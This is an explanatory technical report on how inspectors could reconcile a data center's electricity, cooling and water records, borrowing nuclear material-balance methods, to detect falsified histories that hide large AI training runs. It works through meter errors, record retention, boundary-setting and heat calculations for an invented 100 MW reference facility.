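# Reconciling power, cooling and computing records to detect falsified data-center histories

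## What is being balanced, and why nuclear accounting is the model

Reconciling a data center's records means testing the operator's account of the past against physical quantities that have to agree with one another. A data center is one or more buildings full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Suppose an inspector arrives at one in October and wants to know what it was doing between March and August. The computers have long been running other work, but the inspector can get a facility history, which is the operator's own account of how much electricity the site drew, how it disposed of the heat and what it computed. The inspector then has to judge whether that account is true.

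Detecting falsified histories matters because several proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would ban or license training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, above a certain size. US Executive Order 14110 set a milder rule, temporarily requiring reports on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). A developer could conceal a run by leaving it out of the history or recording it as something else. Outsiders cannot replay the missing computation, but a large run uses a lot of electricity, which becomes heat, and this leaves traces in power bills, water bills and pump logs. To hide the run, the developer would have to falsify all these records by matching amounts.

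### From the grid connection to the cooling tower

Electricity reaches the site from the grid at high voltage. Transformers and power supplies lower the voltage, lose a little of the energy as heat, and pass the rest to the servers. The chips use it to switch transistors and move data, and nearly all of it becomes heat in the same room. Almost none is stored in the results, since a drive that holds a trained model stores no more usable energy than one that holds noise. The cooling plant for a hall that draws one megawatt must therefore remove about one megawatt of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this equality to work out how visible a hidden facility would be. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used NVIDIA AI chip) draws about 10 MW and has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat.

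Air or liquid carries heat from the chips to equipment that releases it outdoors. Cooling towers release it by evaporating water. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt per hour. Chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, can release the heat without evaporating water, but they need a lot of electricity. So water readings are useful at some sites but nearly worthless at those that evaporate little or no water.

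An inspector also has to separate the energy used for computing from the facility's other energy use. IT energy is the electricity that reaches servers, storage and network equipment, which excludes cooling and power-conversion losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility energy to IT energy, so a PUE of 1 would mean that all the facility's energy reached the IT equipment.

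The reference facility is an invented site that draws a steady 100 MW at its grid connection and has a PUE of 1.25. Its computers take 80 MW, and cooling and conversion losses take the other 20 MW. The inspector totals the flows over a stretch of time called the balance period. Over a balance period of 30 days, the site draws 72,000 MWh, of which 57,600 MWh is IT energy. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about a kilowatt per chip, it would house about 100,000 H100s. If cooling towers handled all the heat, the range that Baker and colleagues cite would put water use at 180,000 to 290,000 litres an hour, or roughly 130 to 209 million litres over the 30 days.

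The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Every chip has a published peak rate, and utilization is the share of that peak a workload achieves. NVIDIA's A100, the older chip on which Kimpson and colleagues made their measurements, peaks at 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit number formats. Ten thousand A100s would take about 74 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 50 percent utilization, and 148 days at 25 percent. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the implementation, though about half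 is common in training. The number of operations performed is therefore very uncertain even when the number of chips that were on, and for how long, is known.

### The nuclear material balance

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a version of this problem for decades. A plant operator declares how much uranium or plutonium the plant holds, and inspectors have to find out whether any is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep such material in peaceful use, uses accounting as its fundamental measure and containment and surveillance as complements.

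The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) gives the procedure. The state and the agency agree on how the accounting will work at each facility, which they divide into one or more material balance areas. The boundary of such an area has to be such that someone can measure every transfer across it and can take stock of everything inside. Movements within the area do not enter the account. At the end of each balance period the staff take a physical inventory. In between they keep a running total, the book inventory, which is the last physical inventory plus whatever has come in and minus whatever has gone out. The difference between the book inventory and the new physical inventory is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives the usual notation in a reference entry, DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*:

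MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the beginning physical inventory, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the ending physical inventory. Suppose a fuel plant starts a period with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If staff find 517 kg at the stocktake, then MUF = (500 + 300 − 280) − 517 = 3 kg. MUF is positive when staff find less than the books show, and negative when they find more.

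Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on the plant. Some plants hold their material as countable items, such as the fuel assemblies at a reactor. Their MUF should be zero, and DOE advises investigating any other value, though the cause may be only a bookkeeping mistake. At a plant that handles loose material, as powder, liquid or gas, MUF is never exactly zero. Scales, samples and laboratory analyses all introduce errors, and some of the material clings to pipes and filters, where it isn't weighed. If the scale at the receiving dock reads half a percent high, that alone explains about 1.5 kg of the 3 kg in the example. The IAEA therefore treats MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, and does not regard a non-zero value in itself as a sign of diversion. It wants the value to lie within the measurement uncertainty of the balance, which the plant must calculate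 from the errors of its instruments.

### What carries over to a data center

The corresponding balance for a data center is:

energy in = heat out + change in stored energy

The discrepancy is whatever remains when an inspector puts recorded figures into it and allows for known losses. Much of the nuclear routine carries over. The inspector needs a balance area, with a boundary that every cable and pipe crosses at a known point, and a balance period with a clean start and end. Independent records matter as much as they do at a fuel plant. Nuclear accountants speak of a shipper/receiver difference when the sender's figure and the recipient's figure for the same batch disagree, and a utility's bill and a site's own incoming meter allow the same comparison. As far as energy goes, a data center is also a bulk plant. Its meters have errors and some heat escapes through the walls, so its balance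 will not close at zero either. (The chips are another matter. They are countable items, and a missing rack is a missing rack.)

The two cases first differ in the stored-energy term. A fuel plant may hold a large stock of material, and taking an inventory of it is serious work. A data center stores almost no energy. Batteries that could power the whole reference facility for ten minutes would hold about 17 MWh, or about 0.02 percent of what the site draws in 30 days. This makes the balance easier to calculate, but it also leaves less for an inspector to check. An inspector who doubts a uranium figure can go back and weigh the uranium, whereas last spring's heat has dispersed into the atmosphere, leaving only the records to examine.

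A more important difference is that stealing uranium leaves a shortfall in the stock, while a concealed computing run leaves none in the energy balance. The run's electricity comes in through the same cables as everything else, and its heat goes out through the same cooling towers. If the operator reports both honestly, electricity and heat agree and the run stays hidden. Comparing electricity with heat and water therefore tests the power record. It can catch an operator who has understated the electricity to hide the run, because the heat is then too large for the reported electricity. An operator who doesn't alter the power figures must instead explain IT energy for which the history lists no work.

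Relabelled work is harder to find. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a facility that declares inference (running finished models) but carries out a training run instead. The paper models the facility's power as a fixed overhead plus the load from AI work, and looks for training in how that load fluctuates. A monthly total could be the same for inference and training.

No conservation law links energy to computation. Energy that enters a data center has to leave it, but operations are not conserved, and no instrument at the boundary counts them. Kimpson and colleagues write a machine's power as the energy used per operation times the rate of operations, plus overhead such as idle draw and cooling. The energy per operation varies with how the machine executes the work, so a few energy-intensive operations can draw the same power as many efficient ones. Someone therefore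 has to measure the conversion between energy and computation on real hardware, and the result is a range. The inference is simple only when power is zero. Scher and Thiergart (2025) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that switched-off chips draw no power and cannot contribute to a violation.

Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the operator cannot forge the meter readings and that the declared workload really ran. An inspector who has only a facility history cannot take either for granted. Checking electricity against heat and water can partly justify trusting the meter. Other methods, such as re-running parts of the declared work, are needed to check whether it ran at all.

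### Energy balances in proposals for verifying AI agreements

Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among ten verification methods, and class it as one a state can use without the other side's permission. The state would use either grid data obtained through espionage or devices that measure grid activity. They think a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a data center should be enough to reasonably approximate the FLOP completed there. As a precedent, they cite researchers in economics who compared China's reported GDP growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high. They concede that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

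Later work suggests that even the conversion is optimistic. Kimpson and colleagues measured A100s and concluded that power readings alone set only a loose limit on computation, and that a verifier needs additional information about how the work ran to get a much tighter one.

Baker and colleagues come closest to the nuclear model because they deliberately adapted a framework that the IAEA uses. They want to establish that the operator has declared, and the rules permit, every large-scale use of AI chips, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. This involves searching for undeclared data centers and checking that the declarations include every large use of the chips at declared ones. They check this by compute accounting, which means estimating the site's total computing, working out how much of it the declared workloads explain, and seeing whether they cover nearly all of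 it. On the reference facility, a use of 5,000 chips would be a twentieth of the whole, so the unexplained share must be smaller than that to rule out such a use.

Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electricity but preferred chips, because electricity has so many other uses. High-end AI chips are relatively specialized and, in large numbers, bulky. Large-scale electricity use is hard to hide too, but a verifier accounting for all of a country's power would also have to look into its smelters and hospitals, which would be intrusive. Water also has many other uses, and some data centers use hardly any. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the same problem with finding hidden sites. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load in its records, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants run steady loads too.

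This objection applies to searching a grid or a country. It is much weaker inside a known data center, where nearly all the electricity goes to computers and the equipment that serves them. An energy balance cannot replace compute accounting there, because it does not count operations, but it can check the power readings on which some estimates of computation depend. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a verifier could compare measured power with the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat emissions as a sanity check.

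The check is also fairly cheap. By one estimate, a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, whereas precise readings for individual chips could require changes to the server design. The verifier loses precision, because a site-wide figure includes pumps, fans and other equipment whose share somebody has to estimate and subtract.

Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy gives the best overview of the proposals as of 2026. It covers eight proposals and sorts their measures by whether they aim to keep monitored facilities within the rules, keep control of new chips, or find hidden capacity. Four of the eight would ban training outright above a set size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Where the limit falls in this thousandfold range greatly affects whether a forbidden run would stand out in a site's energy account. Five of the eight include power consumption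 monitoring as a way to find hidden sites. The proposal by Baker and colleagues is not one of the five, since its power sensors come under the monitoring of known facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime for known facilities that consists of inspectors with standing access, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and the re-running of declared work, with complete shutdown as a last resort. They expect this regime to be sufficient, but most of it monitors chips as they run. To audit past training, they list cryptographic proofs and re-execution, both of which start from a run that the operator has declared. Their categories do not explicitly include a comparison of past power, cooling and computing records. Yet they also expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations when an agreement takes effect, and inspectors would not have observed what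 the facilities holding those chips did before then.

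## Setting the boundary and gathering the records

A balance can test only the flows that someone has counted, so an inspector first has to decide where the data center begins and ends, then find a record of everything that crosses that boundary before comparing the records.

The reference facility has room for 100 MW of IT equipment. From here on, the calculations use 1.3 kW for each H100-class accelerator, or AI chip, including its share of the server around it, instead of the rough kilowatt per chip. That gives about 77,000 accelerators. They don't run at full power all the time, so the true average IT draw is 80 MW, or 701 GWh a year. The facility draws an average of 100 MW from the grid, or 876 GWh a year (this average happens to equal the IT capacity). Cooling is evaporative, and at the rates that Baker and colleagues cite, the towers would use 1.6 to 2.5 billion litres of water a year.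 The inspector knows none of these averages for certain, and the averages in the facility history may be lower.

### Drawing the balance area

At the reference facility, the outer boundary runs through the high-voltage side of the main transformers, the output terminals of the generators, the water intake and the drain, where meters can measure what crosses it. Most of the heat leaves through the tops of the cooling towers, where metering is impractical, so the inspector has to calculate that heat from readings taken inside the boundary.

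The site fence is often the wrong boundary, because a cooling plant may also serve an office block next door. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which obliges larger data centers to report their energy and water use, lets the operator of a mixed building count only the data center's share of the water, and estimate that share if necessary. This is reasonable for statistics, but it would leave an inspector relying on a number that nobody measured. It is safer to widen the boundary to include the whole cooling plant and meter what goes to the offices as an outflow.

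Widening the boundary does not help with a run that spans several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training could allow many data centers to work as one. If a run were spread evenly over ten sites, each site's account would include only a tenth of its energy, so inspectors would need to use the same balance period at all ten to calculate the total.

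Inside the outer boundary, the inspector can divide the site along the path of the electricity, so that whatever leaves one area enters the next. The path starts at the grid intake, where the utility has its billing meter. Generators and solar panels on the site add power behind that meter, so the EU regulation calls for measuring points at the primary supply, the secondary supply and every additional one, upstream of the switchgear that selects between them. Leaving one out can distort the account. Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a policy paper on data-center reporting, describes a voltage disturbance in Virginia that made 60 data centers disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators. If the reference facility ran on generators for six hours, the utility's record would be missing 600 MWh even though the servers had worked as usual.

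Generator output is often poorly measured. Verizon (2026) reported the EU indicators for a small data center at Saint-Denis in France, including a figure of 72,650 kWh for its backup generators' energy in 2025. That is exactly 7,265 litres of fuel multiplied by 10 kWh per litre, a conversion factor that appears on the form. Ten kilowatt-hours is roughly the heat content of a litre of diesel, and a generator turns perhaps a third of it into electricity. An inspector who added the whole figure to the grid supply would count energy lost as heat as electricity supplied to the servers.

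An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) uses batteries to carry the load for a few minutes when the grid fails, and power distribution units split its output among the racks. The EU regulation defines IT energy as what passes through every UPS that feeds IT equipment, so it includes any losses between the UPS and the racks. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a July 2026 draft of newer EU rules moved the measuring point from the distribution unit to the rack. If the equipment in between lost 2 percent of the power, this change would lower the reference facility's recorded IT energy by 14 GWh a year with the servers doing the same work. Comparing records from different years therefore requires knowing where the energy was measured in each year.

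To calculate a quantity of heat, the inspector needs both the coolant's flow rate and how much it warms up. Server halls have many temperature sensors, but temperature alone is not enough. The EU regulation requires operators to report the average temperature of the fluid, but not its flow rate.

The useful measuring points at the cooling plant are the electricity supply to the pumps, fans and chillers, and the flow and temperature of the water on either side of the plant. Large sites usually have meters at these points, but Wang, Han and Wei (2025) observe in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* that small and medium sites, particularly those inside larger buildings, often have no submeters.

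Some of the water that enters the plant leaves without evaporating. Operators flush some down the drain to stop minerals building up, and the moving air carries off a little as droplets. The EU regulation requires operators to report all incoming water but not the discharge, so the reported figure overstates evaporation by an unknown amount. Water from a well or river needs its own meter because it does not pass through the water company's.

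Dividing the site this way helps to locate a discrepancy. If the grid intake and cooling plant records agree, but the UPS meters read 5 MW less than both imply, the discrepancy must arise between the main switchboard and the halls. The inspector can then examine a few equipment rooms instead of the whole site. But each internal boundary needs another meter, which adds its own error, so it makes sense to draw only those boundaries where existing meters can measure the flow.

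### What the records hold, and for how long

| Record | What it holds | Time resolution | How long it lasts | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical monitoring | Power and energy at switchboards, UPS units and sometimes racks | Typically 15 to 60 minutes, sometimes finer | The operator decides | Electrical staff, monitoring contractor |
| Building-management archive | Temperatures, humidity, air and water flow, set points, equipment status | 15, 30 or 60 minutes | The operator decides | Controls staff, controls contractor |
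| Chiller and pump logs | Running hours, speeds, loads, water temperatures | As above if networked, otherwise whatever the machine or its attendant notes | The operator decides | Plant staff, maintenance contractor |
| Water meters | Volume supplied, less often volume discharged | One reading per bill, or finer if wired to the building system | The water company keeps its own readings; the operator decides for the rest | Water company for the supply meter, operator for the others |
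| Job-scheduler accounts | Who ran a job, on which machines, from when to when | Start and end of each job | The system administrator decides | System administrators |

The intervals for building systems come from *M&V Guidelines*, a data-center addendum that Traber, Greenberg and colleagues wrote for the US Federal Energy Management Program. The program uses such measurements to check whether contractors have delivered promised energy savings, so the guidance describes good practice at sites with a reason to measure. An ordinary data center may log less. The addendum's list of useful parameters, which would suit an inspector well, includes the power demand of the IT equipment and its supporting systems, water pressure and flow, supply and return water temperatures, and the weather outside.

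A job scheduler is a program that assigns work to servers. Its records come closest to documenting the declared computation, but they are also the least constrained by physics, because an administrator can rename a job without changing any meter reading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centers keep a registry of what their chips did, for a verifier to check.

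Whether falsification can be detected may depend on how long the site keeps its records. If an inspector arrives on 1 October to examine March to August, a log that overwrites entries after 90 days will go back only to early July, and four of the six months will be missing. The EU regulation's ten-year retention rule covers the list of measurement points and devices but does not mention their readings. An operator filing in May needs consumption data from January of the previous year, sixteen months earlier, but a running total would be enough for that. Traber and colleagues call for yearly reviews of the building system's logs, so sites that follow the guidance should keep those logs for at least a year. For one type of upgrade, they also want at least 12 months of past utility data, and preferably 24 or more, so they evidently expect sites to be able to get it.

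Most of these retention periods are software settings, so the inspector should first ask the operator to stop all deletion and hand over copies. Some systems also replace old readings with hourly or daily averages, which preserves the energy total but removes the short fluctuations that later checks of the time series use.

Two further problems affect honest records. Sensors drift out of calibration, and Traber and colleagues note that in a large data center it is not unusual for some cooling units to humidify the air while others dry it. Records may also start and end at different times. A utility's billing month may end on the 17th and the operator's on the 30th. At the reference facility, a mismatch of one day in a 30-day balance period amounts to 2,400 MWh, or more than 3 percent of the total. An hour's slip, which a daylight-saving mistake could cause, is 100 MWh, or 0.14 percent. Interval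 readings allow the inspector to align all the records to the same start and end times, which is not possible with monthly totals.

### Independence

Suppose the operator hands over electrical readings, coolant temperatures, pump speeds and water volumes, and all four agree. If they came from one database that the operator's staff can edit, this agreement is weak evidence, because whoever changed one could have changed the others to match. Statistics has a formula for the similar case of readings with correlated errors. If n readings are equally precise and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, their average is as good as the average of

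n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readings. Four unrelated readings count as four, but at a correlation of 0.9 they count as 1.08. Nobody can measure the correlation between falsifications that may or may not have happened, so the inspector has no real number to put in. Still, the formula gives a sense of how little a fourth export from the same database adds.

Some dependence between records is harder to spot. A building-management system may take its power readings from the same meters as the electrical monitoring system, in which case comparing the two only checks that the readings were copied correctly. Verizon's disclosure appears to contain another case. It lists an installed IT power demand of 764 kW and IT energy of 6,690,976 kWh for 2025, which works out to an average of 763.8 kW. The EU regulation defines installed demand as the sum of the equipment's nominal ratings, and servers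 normally average well below those. Such a close match suggests that someone calculated one figure from the other. This is probably just a reporting shortcut, but an inspector should treat the two entries as one measurement.

The date a record left the operator's control also matters. An operator's own filing in a government database records what the operator claimed at the time, but doesn't show whether the claim was true. If the reference facility's operator reports 701 GWh of IT energy in May and an inspector receives a history in October that adds up to 640 GWh, the operator has to explain the difference.

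Records that another party measured are worth more than the operator's own. Electricity and water utilities have their own meters and an interest in billing for everything they supply. Wang and colleagues warn that operators may underreport consumption because of cost or regulatory pressure, and they criticize EU reporting for having no direct link to electricity meters. They propose registering each facility with a link to its metered time series in the grid operator's systems. They want better energy statistics, but the link would also give an inspector a detailed series that the data center's staff cannot edit. However, Maksimov reports that most large loads lack real-time monitoring, so engineers investigating a grid disturbance have to use recordings taken near the site. A state-owned utility is also hardly independent when the suspected party is the government that owns it.

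The best record would come from a sealed meter that belongs to the inspector. A meter installed in October cannot record what happened the previous March, but running it beside the operator's meter for a few weeks can show whether the operator's meter reads correctly now. If the list of devices shows that the operator's meter was already in place in March, and its seals are intact, the inspector has some reason to trust the older readings too. The EU's ten-year rule helps here because it preserves this list.

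### Checking the building against its drawings

Power and cooling records can agree with each other and still leave out part of the building. If an unmetered cable feeds a hall that has its own cooling, neither the electricity nor the heat appears in the records. Only an inspection of the building itself can rule this out. Nuclear inspectors have an equivalent procedure, called design information verification, in which they compare a plant with the design that the operator or the state supplied.

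To trace the electricity, the inspector uses the single-line diagram, which shows every transformer, switchboard, breaker and feeder. The inspector starts at the substation, follows each feeder to its end and notes which meter covers it. A feeder that no meter covers is a gap in the account, whether or not it is on the drawing. Piping diagrams serve the same purpose for cooling water. Many of the bypasses an inspector finds this way will have ordinary engineering purposes. For example, a UPS usually has a bypass so that technicians can service it while the servers stay on, and a meter inside the UPS misses the power that goes through the bypass. The drawing shows where the meter is, and the maintenance log should show when technicians used the bypass.

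Suppose the inspector finds an unmetered 5 MW feeder that serves racks in one of the reference facility's halls. It could supply about 3,800 accelerators. Over 30 days it would carry 3,600 MWh, or 5 percent of the recorded grid supply. If the hall shares the main cooling plant, the plant's heat readings will exceed the recorded electricity by about the same amount, so the balance would already have shown a discrepancy, which the inspector could explain from the drawings. If the hall has separate cooling, only the walk-through would reveal the feeder.

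Inspectors can also check the size of the equipment. With every server at full power and the same PUE, the reference facility would need 125 MW. Transformers and cooling towers with far more capacity than that need explaining, though the reason is often innocent. Data centers keep spare equipment in case of failure, and a site built to the 2N standard has two of everything. The EU regulation requires operators to state their level of redundancy, so inspectors can allow for it. During the same visit, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. At eight accelerators per server, they would have about 9,600 servers to count.

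The drawings come from the operator, so they also need independent corroboration. The local authority may hold plans from the building permit, and the utility should have the peak demand the operator declared when applying for a grid connection. Establishing what was there in March is harder, because the inspector sees the building as it stands in October. Contractors' invoices, dated revisions of the drawings and the history of measurement points can help.

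### What operators must already report

In the European Union, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand must report to a European database by 15 May each year. They report the previous calendar year's total energy, generator energy, IT energy, water and reused heat, along with server and storage capacity and data traffic. PUE and a similar ratio for water can be calculated from these figures. The figures cover electricity well, but they omit heat released into the air and do not describe what the servers computed. Server capacity includes only equipment in place on 31 December, so machines removed in November do not appear.

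The filings are also slow to arrive. The one covering March to August 2026 is due in May 2027 and will contain only totals for the whole year. The Commission can see every filing and each member state can see those from its own territory, but both must keep individual figures confidential. An international inspectorate would need separate permission to use them.

A newer scheme will make a little more information public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) appeared on 21 September 2026, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. It introduces a label that grades each site's PUE and water use from A to G. The lowest water grade starts above 1.0 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability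 Ratings* (2026). The reference facility uses at least 2.25, so it would get a G. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), and will not disclose a site's total electricity use.

An outsider who obtained that total from the utility could still estimate the IT energy by dividing it by the published PUE, although the PUE is the operator's own figure. Member states get time to check the filings before the labels come out. Independent auditing is further off. Under the July draft that Linklaters describes, the Commission would only consider partial certification or auditing, as part of a review due by the end of 2028. Sites that serve only defence and civil protection do not have to report to the database, which is a serious gap if the run in question belongs to a government.

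The United States had no comparable duty in mid-2026. Maksimov found that operators faced no standard reporting requirements for electricity use, and that most of the largest companies published a single company-wide total. Of 13 major operators in a 2024 survey she cites, only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, was running a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area. It covered energy sources, servers and cooling systems. Maksimov wants Congress to make such reporting mandatory and to have AI data centers report training and inference separately, which would give an inspector an official declaration to test.

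On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed a regular annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that about 1,400 respondents would file and that the comment period ends on 26 January 2027. The survey would begin in 2027, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 that relies on a summary by the legal publisher JD Supra. The same article describes two measures for collecting information from utilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, and a bill that Congress passed on 1 December directs the EIA to add computing sites to its existing Form 861. Utilities fill in Form 861 and data-center operators would answer the new survey, so the EIA could eventually receive figures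 for the same site from both.

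## Balancing electricity against heat and water

Once the boundary is drawn and the records are collected, the inspector can add up the figures. To judge the result, they need to know how large a gap untampered instruments could produce.

The reference facility's average draw of 100 MW might be split as follows. Both the site and the split are invented, but the split is plausible for a large data center with cooling towers.

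| Use | Average power | Energy in a day | Where the heat goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer losses | 1 MW | 24 MWh | Outdoor air |
| UPS losses | 4 MW | 96 MWh | Equipment rooms, then chilled water |
| IT equipment | 80 MW | 1,920 MWh | Server halls, then chilled water |
| Chiller compressors | 11 MW | 264 MWh | Tower water |
| Pumps | 2 MW | 48 MWh | Tower water |
| Tower fans, lighting and the rest | 2 MW | 48 MWh | Outdoor air |
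| Total | 100 MW | 2,400 MWh | |

Chilled water circulates between the chillers and the rooms, where it picks up 84 MW of heat. The chillers transfer this heat, plus the heat from their own compressors, to a separate loop of tower water. All the pump heat is assumed, for simplicity, to enter on the tower side, so the towers must remove 97 MW in total. The other 3 MW warms the outdoor air directly.

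### Electricity in and electricity used

The electrical balance compares the grid intake with the sum of the feeders, allowing for what the transformers lose in between. Electricity is the easiest of the three quantities to measure well. Manufacturers sell meters by accuracy class. A class 0.2 meter, a common grade for billing large customers, is accurate to within 0.2 percent over most of its working range, and a class 0.5 meter to within half a percent. A meter at high voltage also needs instrument transformers, which scale the current and voltage down to something it can handle, and these add errors of their own. If the meter, the current transformer and the voltage transformer are all good to 0.2 percent and their errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares:

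√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.35 percent

That is 0.35 MW at the reference facility's intake.

Suppose the site has 20 equal feeders, each with a class 0.5 meter and a class 0.5 current transformer, which together give an error of about 0.7 percent per feeder. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the feeder total is about 0.16 percent. If every meter came from the same batch and reads high by the same amount, the errors don't cancel, and the error in the total stays at about 0.7 percent. With the intake error included, the balance should close to within 0.4 to 0.8 percent, or roughly 280 to 560 MWh over 30 days.

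Averaging reduces random error, which varies from reading to reading, but not systematic error, such as a miscalibration, which pushes every reading the same way. A month of 15-minute readings gives 2,880 values per meter, so averaging removes nearly all the random error, and almost all the remaining uncertainty in the example comes from calibration.

The same applies to the meters in rack power strips. Good ones are accurate to about 1 percent and cheap ones to several percent. With four servers to a rack, the reference facility would have about 2,400 racks. If each meter had an independent error of 1 percent, the error in the total would be only 0.02 percent. But a large operator tends to buy one model in bulk, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. A shared error of 1 percent would put the IT total off by 0.8 MW.

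Wrong settings can cause far larger errors than the accuracy class allows. A meter configured for 4,000-amp current transformers but connected to 3,000-amp ones reads a third too high. The Building and Construction Authority's *Code on Periodic Energy Audit of Building Cooling Systems* (2023), which energy auditors in Singapore follow, has a checklist for such problems. The auditor confirms that the current transformer ratio matches the meter's setting, that the building-management system shows the same number as the meter, and that the meter agrees with the chiller's or pump drive's own display to within 3 percent. An inspector could go through the same list in an afternoon or two. If the ratio is wrong, the inspector can also correct the old readings, because the error multiplies all of them by the same factor.

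Losses need separate treatment because a transformer loses a fixed amount of power whenever it is live, plus an amount that grows with the square of the load. If the reference facility's transformers lose 0.2 MW at no load and 1 MW at 100 MW, then at 50 MW they lose 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.4 MW. Even a poor estimate of this loss would shift the balance by only about 0.1 to 0.2 MW.

UPS losses are larger and harder to predict. Redundant units share the load, so each runs well below its rating, where it may be less efficient. Traber and colleagues warn that manufacturers of equipment with variable efficiency usually quote one figure for one standard condition, which often misrepresents long-term operation. If the reference facility's UPS is 95 percent efficient but the inspector uses a brochure figure of 97 percent, the calculation will leave 1.7 MW unaccounted for. Meters on both sides of the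 UPS avoid this problem.

Power is also lost inside the racks. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, converts alternating current to direct current in its cabinets and then steps the voltage down. Brewer, Wojda and colleagues (2024), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*, built a software model of the machine and ran 183 days of operating records through it. They calculated that the two conversions lost an average of 1.14 MW, or 6.74 percent of the power, with daily figures between 6.26 and 8.36 percent. These losses occur downstream of the UPS, so they count as IT energy, and they become heat in the cabinets like the rest of that energy. An inspector who subtracted them before comparing electricity with heat would create a false gap of nearly 7 percent.

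A backup diesel generator releases its own waste heat through its radiator and exhaust, but the electricity it supplies still becomes heat in the data halls. The chilled-water record can therefore show whether the servers kept working through an outage that left a gap in the utility's record.

Data centers suit this kind of accounting better than most buildings. Traber and colleagues note that these facilities run more steadily than offices, have less varied support systems and are more likely to have meters on individual subsystems, so measuring the whole facility may work well.

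### Measuring heat

With flow and temperature readings, the inspector can calculate the heat that the water carries away:

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

Q is the heat in kilowatts and ṁ the mass of water passing each second, in kilograms. The specific heat, c, is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, about 4.19 kJ for water. ΔT is the temperature rise in kelvins, which are the same size as degrees Celsius. To carry 84 MW at a rise of 10 K, the reference facility has to pump about 2,000 kilograms of chilled water a second. (The IAEA uses the same relation to monitor the power of some research reactors.)

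Suppose each temperature sensor is good to 0.1 K and the flow meter to 1 percent. The rise is the difference between two readings, so both sensor errors enter into it and give √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 K. At a rise of 10 K, this is 1.4 percent, and combining it with the flow error gives

√(1.4² + 1²) ≈ 1.7 percent

At a rise of 5 K, the same 0.14 K is 2.8 percent, and the total uncertainty is 3 percent. For the 84 MW in the chilled water, the uncertainty is about 1.5 MW in the first case and 2.5 MW in the second. The same instruments therefore measure the heat less precisely when the pumps run faster, because the water warms less.

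At Frontier, pump speed depends on the season. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) uses records taken there every ten minutes throughout 2023. The pumps moved about 200 kilograms of coolant a second from November to April and 350 to 400 from May to October, while the heat load stayed between 7 and 12 MW all year. At 9 MW, with the specific heat that the dataset assumes, the coolant would warm by about 12 K in winter and between 6 and 7 K in summer. With the sensors in the example, the error would rise from about 1.5 percent in winter to about 2.4 percent in summer. A balance for March to August would include both flow rates, so an inspector should calculate the error separately for each.

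Calibrating the sensors can greatly reduce the heat error. The code from the Building and Construction Authority requires the auditor to check each permanent temperature sensor against a portable calibrated one, over at least 20 readings, and to recalibrate or replace it if the two differ by more than 0.07 °C on average. Its example plant has temperature sensors accurate to 0.03 °C and flow meters accurate to 0.5 percent, which would bring the heat error at a 6 K rise to about 0.9 percent. A check in October can't establish how accurate the sensors were earlier, but old records sometimes can. If the servers in a hall were off for maintenance in April while the pumps kept running, the supply and return sensors should have read almost the same. Any steady difference between them is an offset that the inspector can subtract from the readings around that date.

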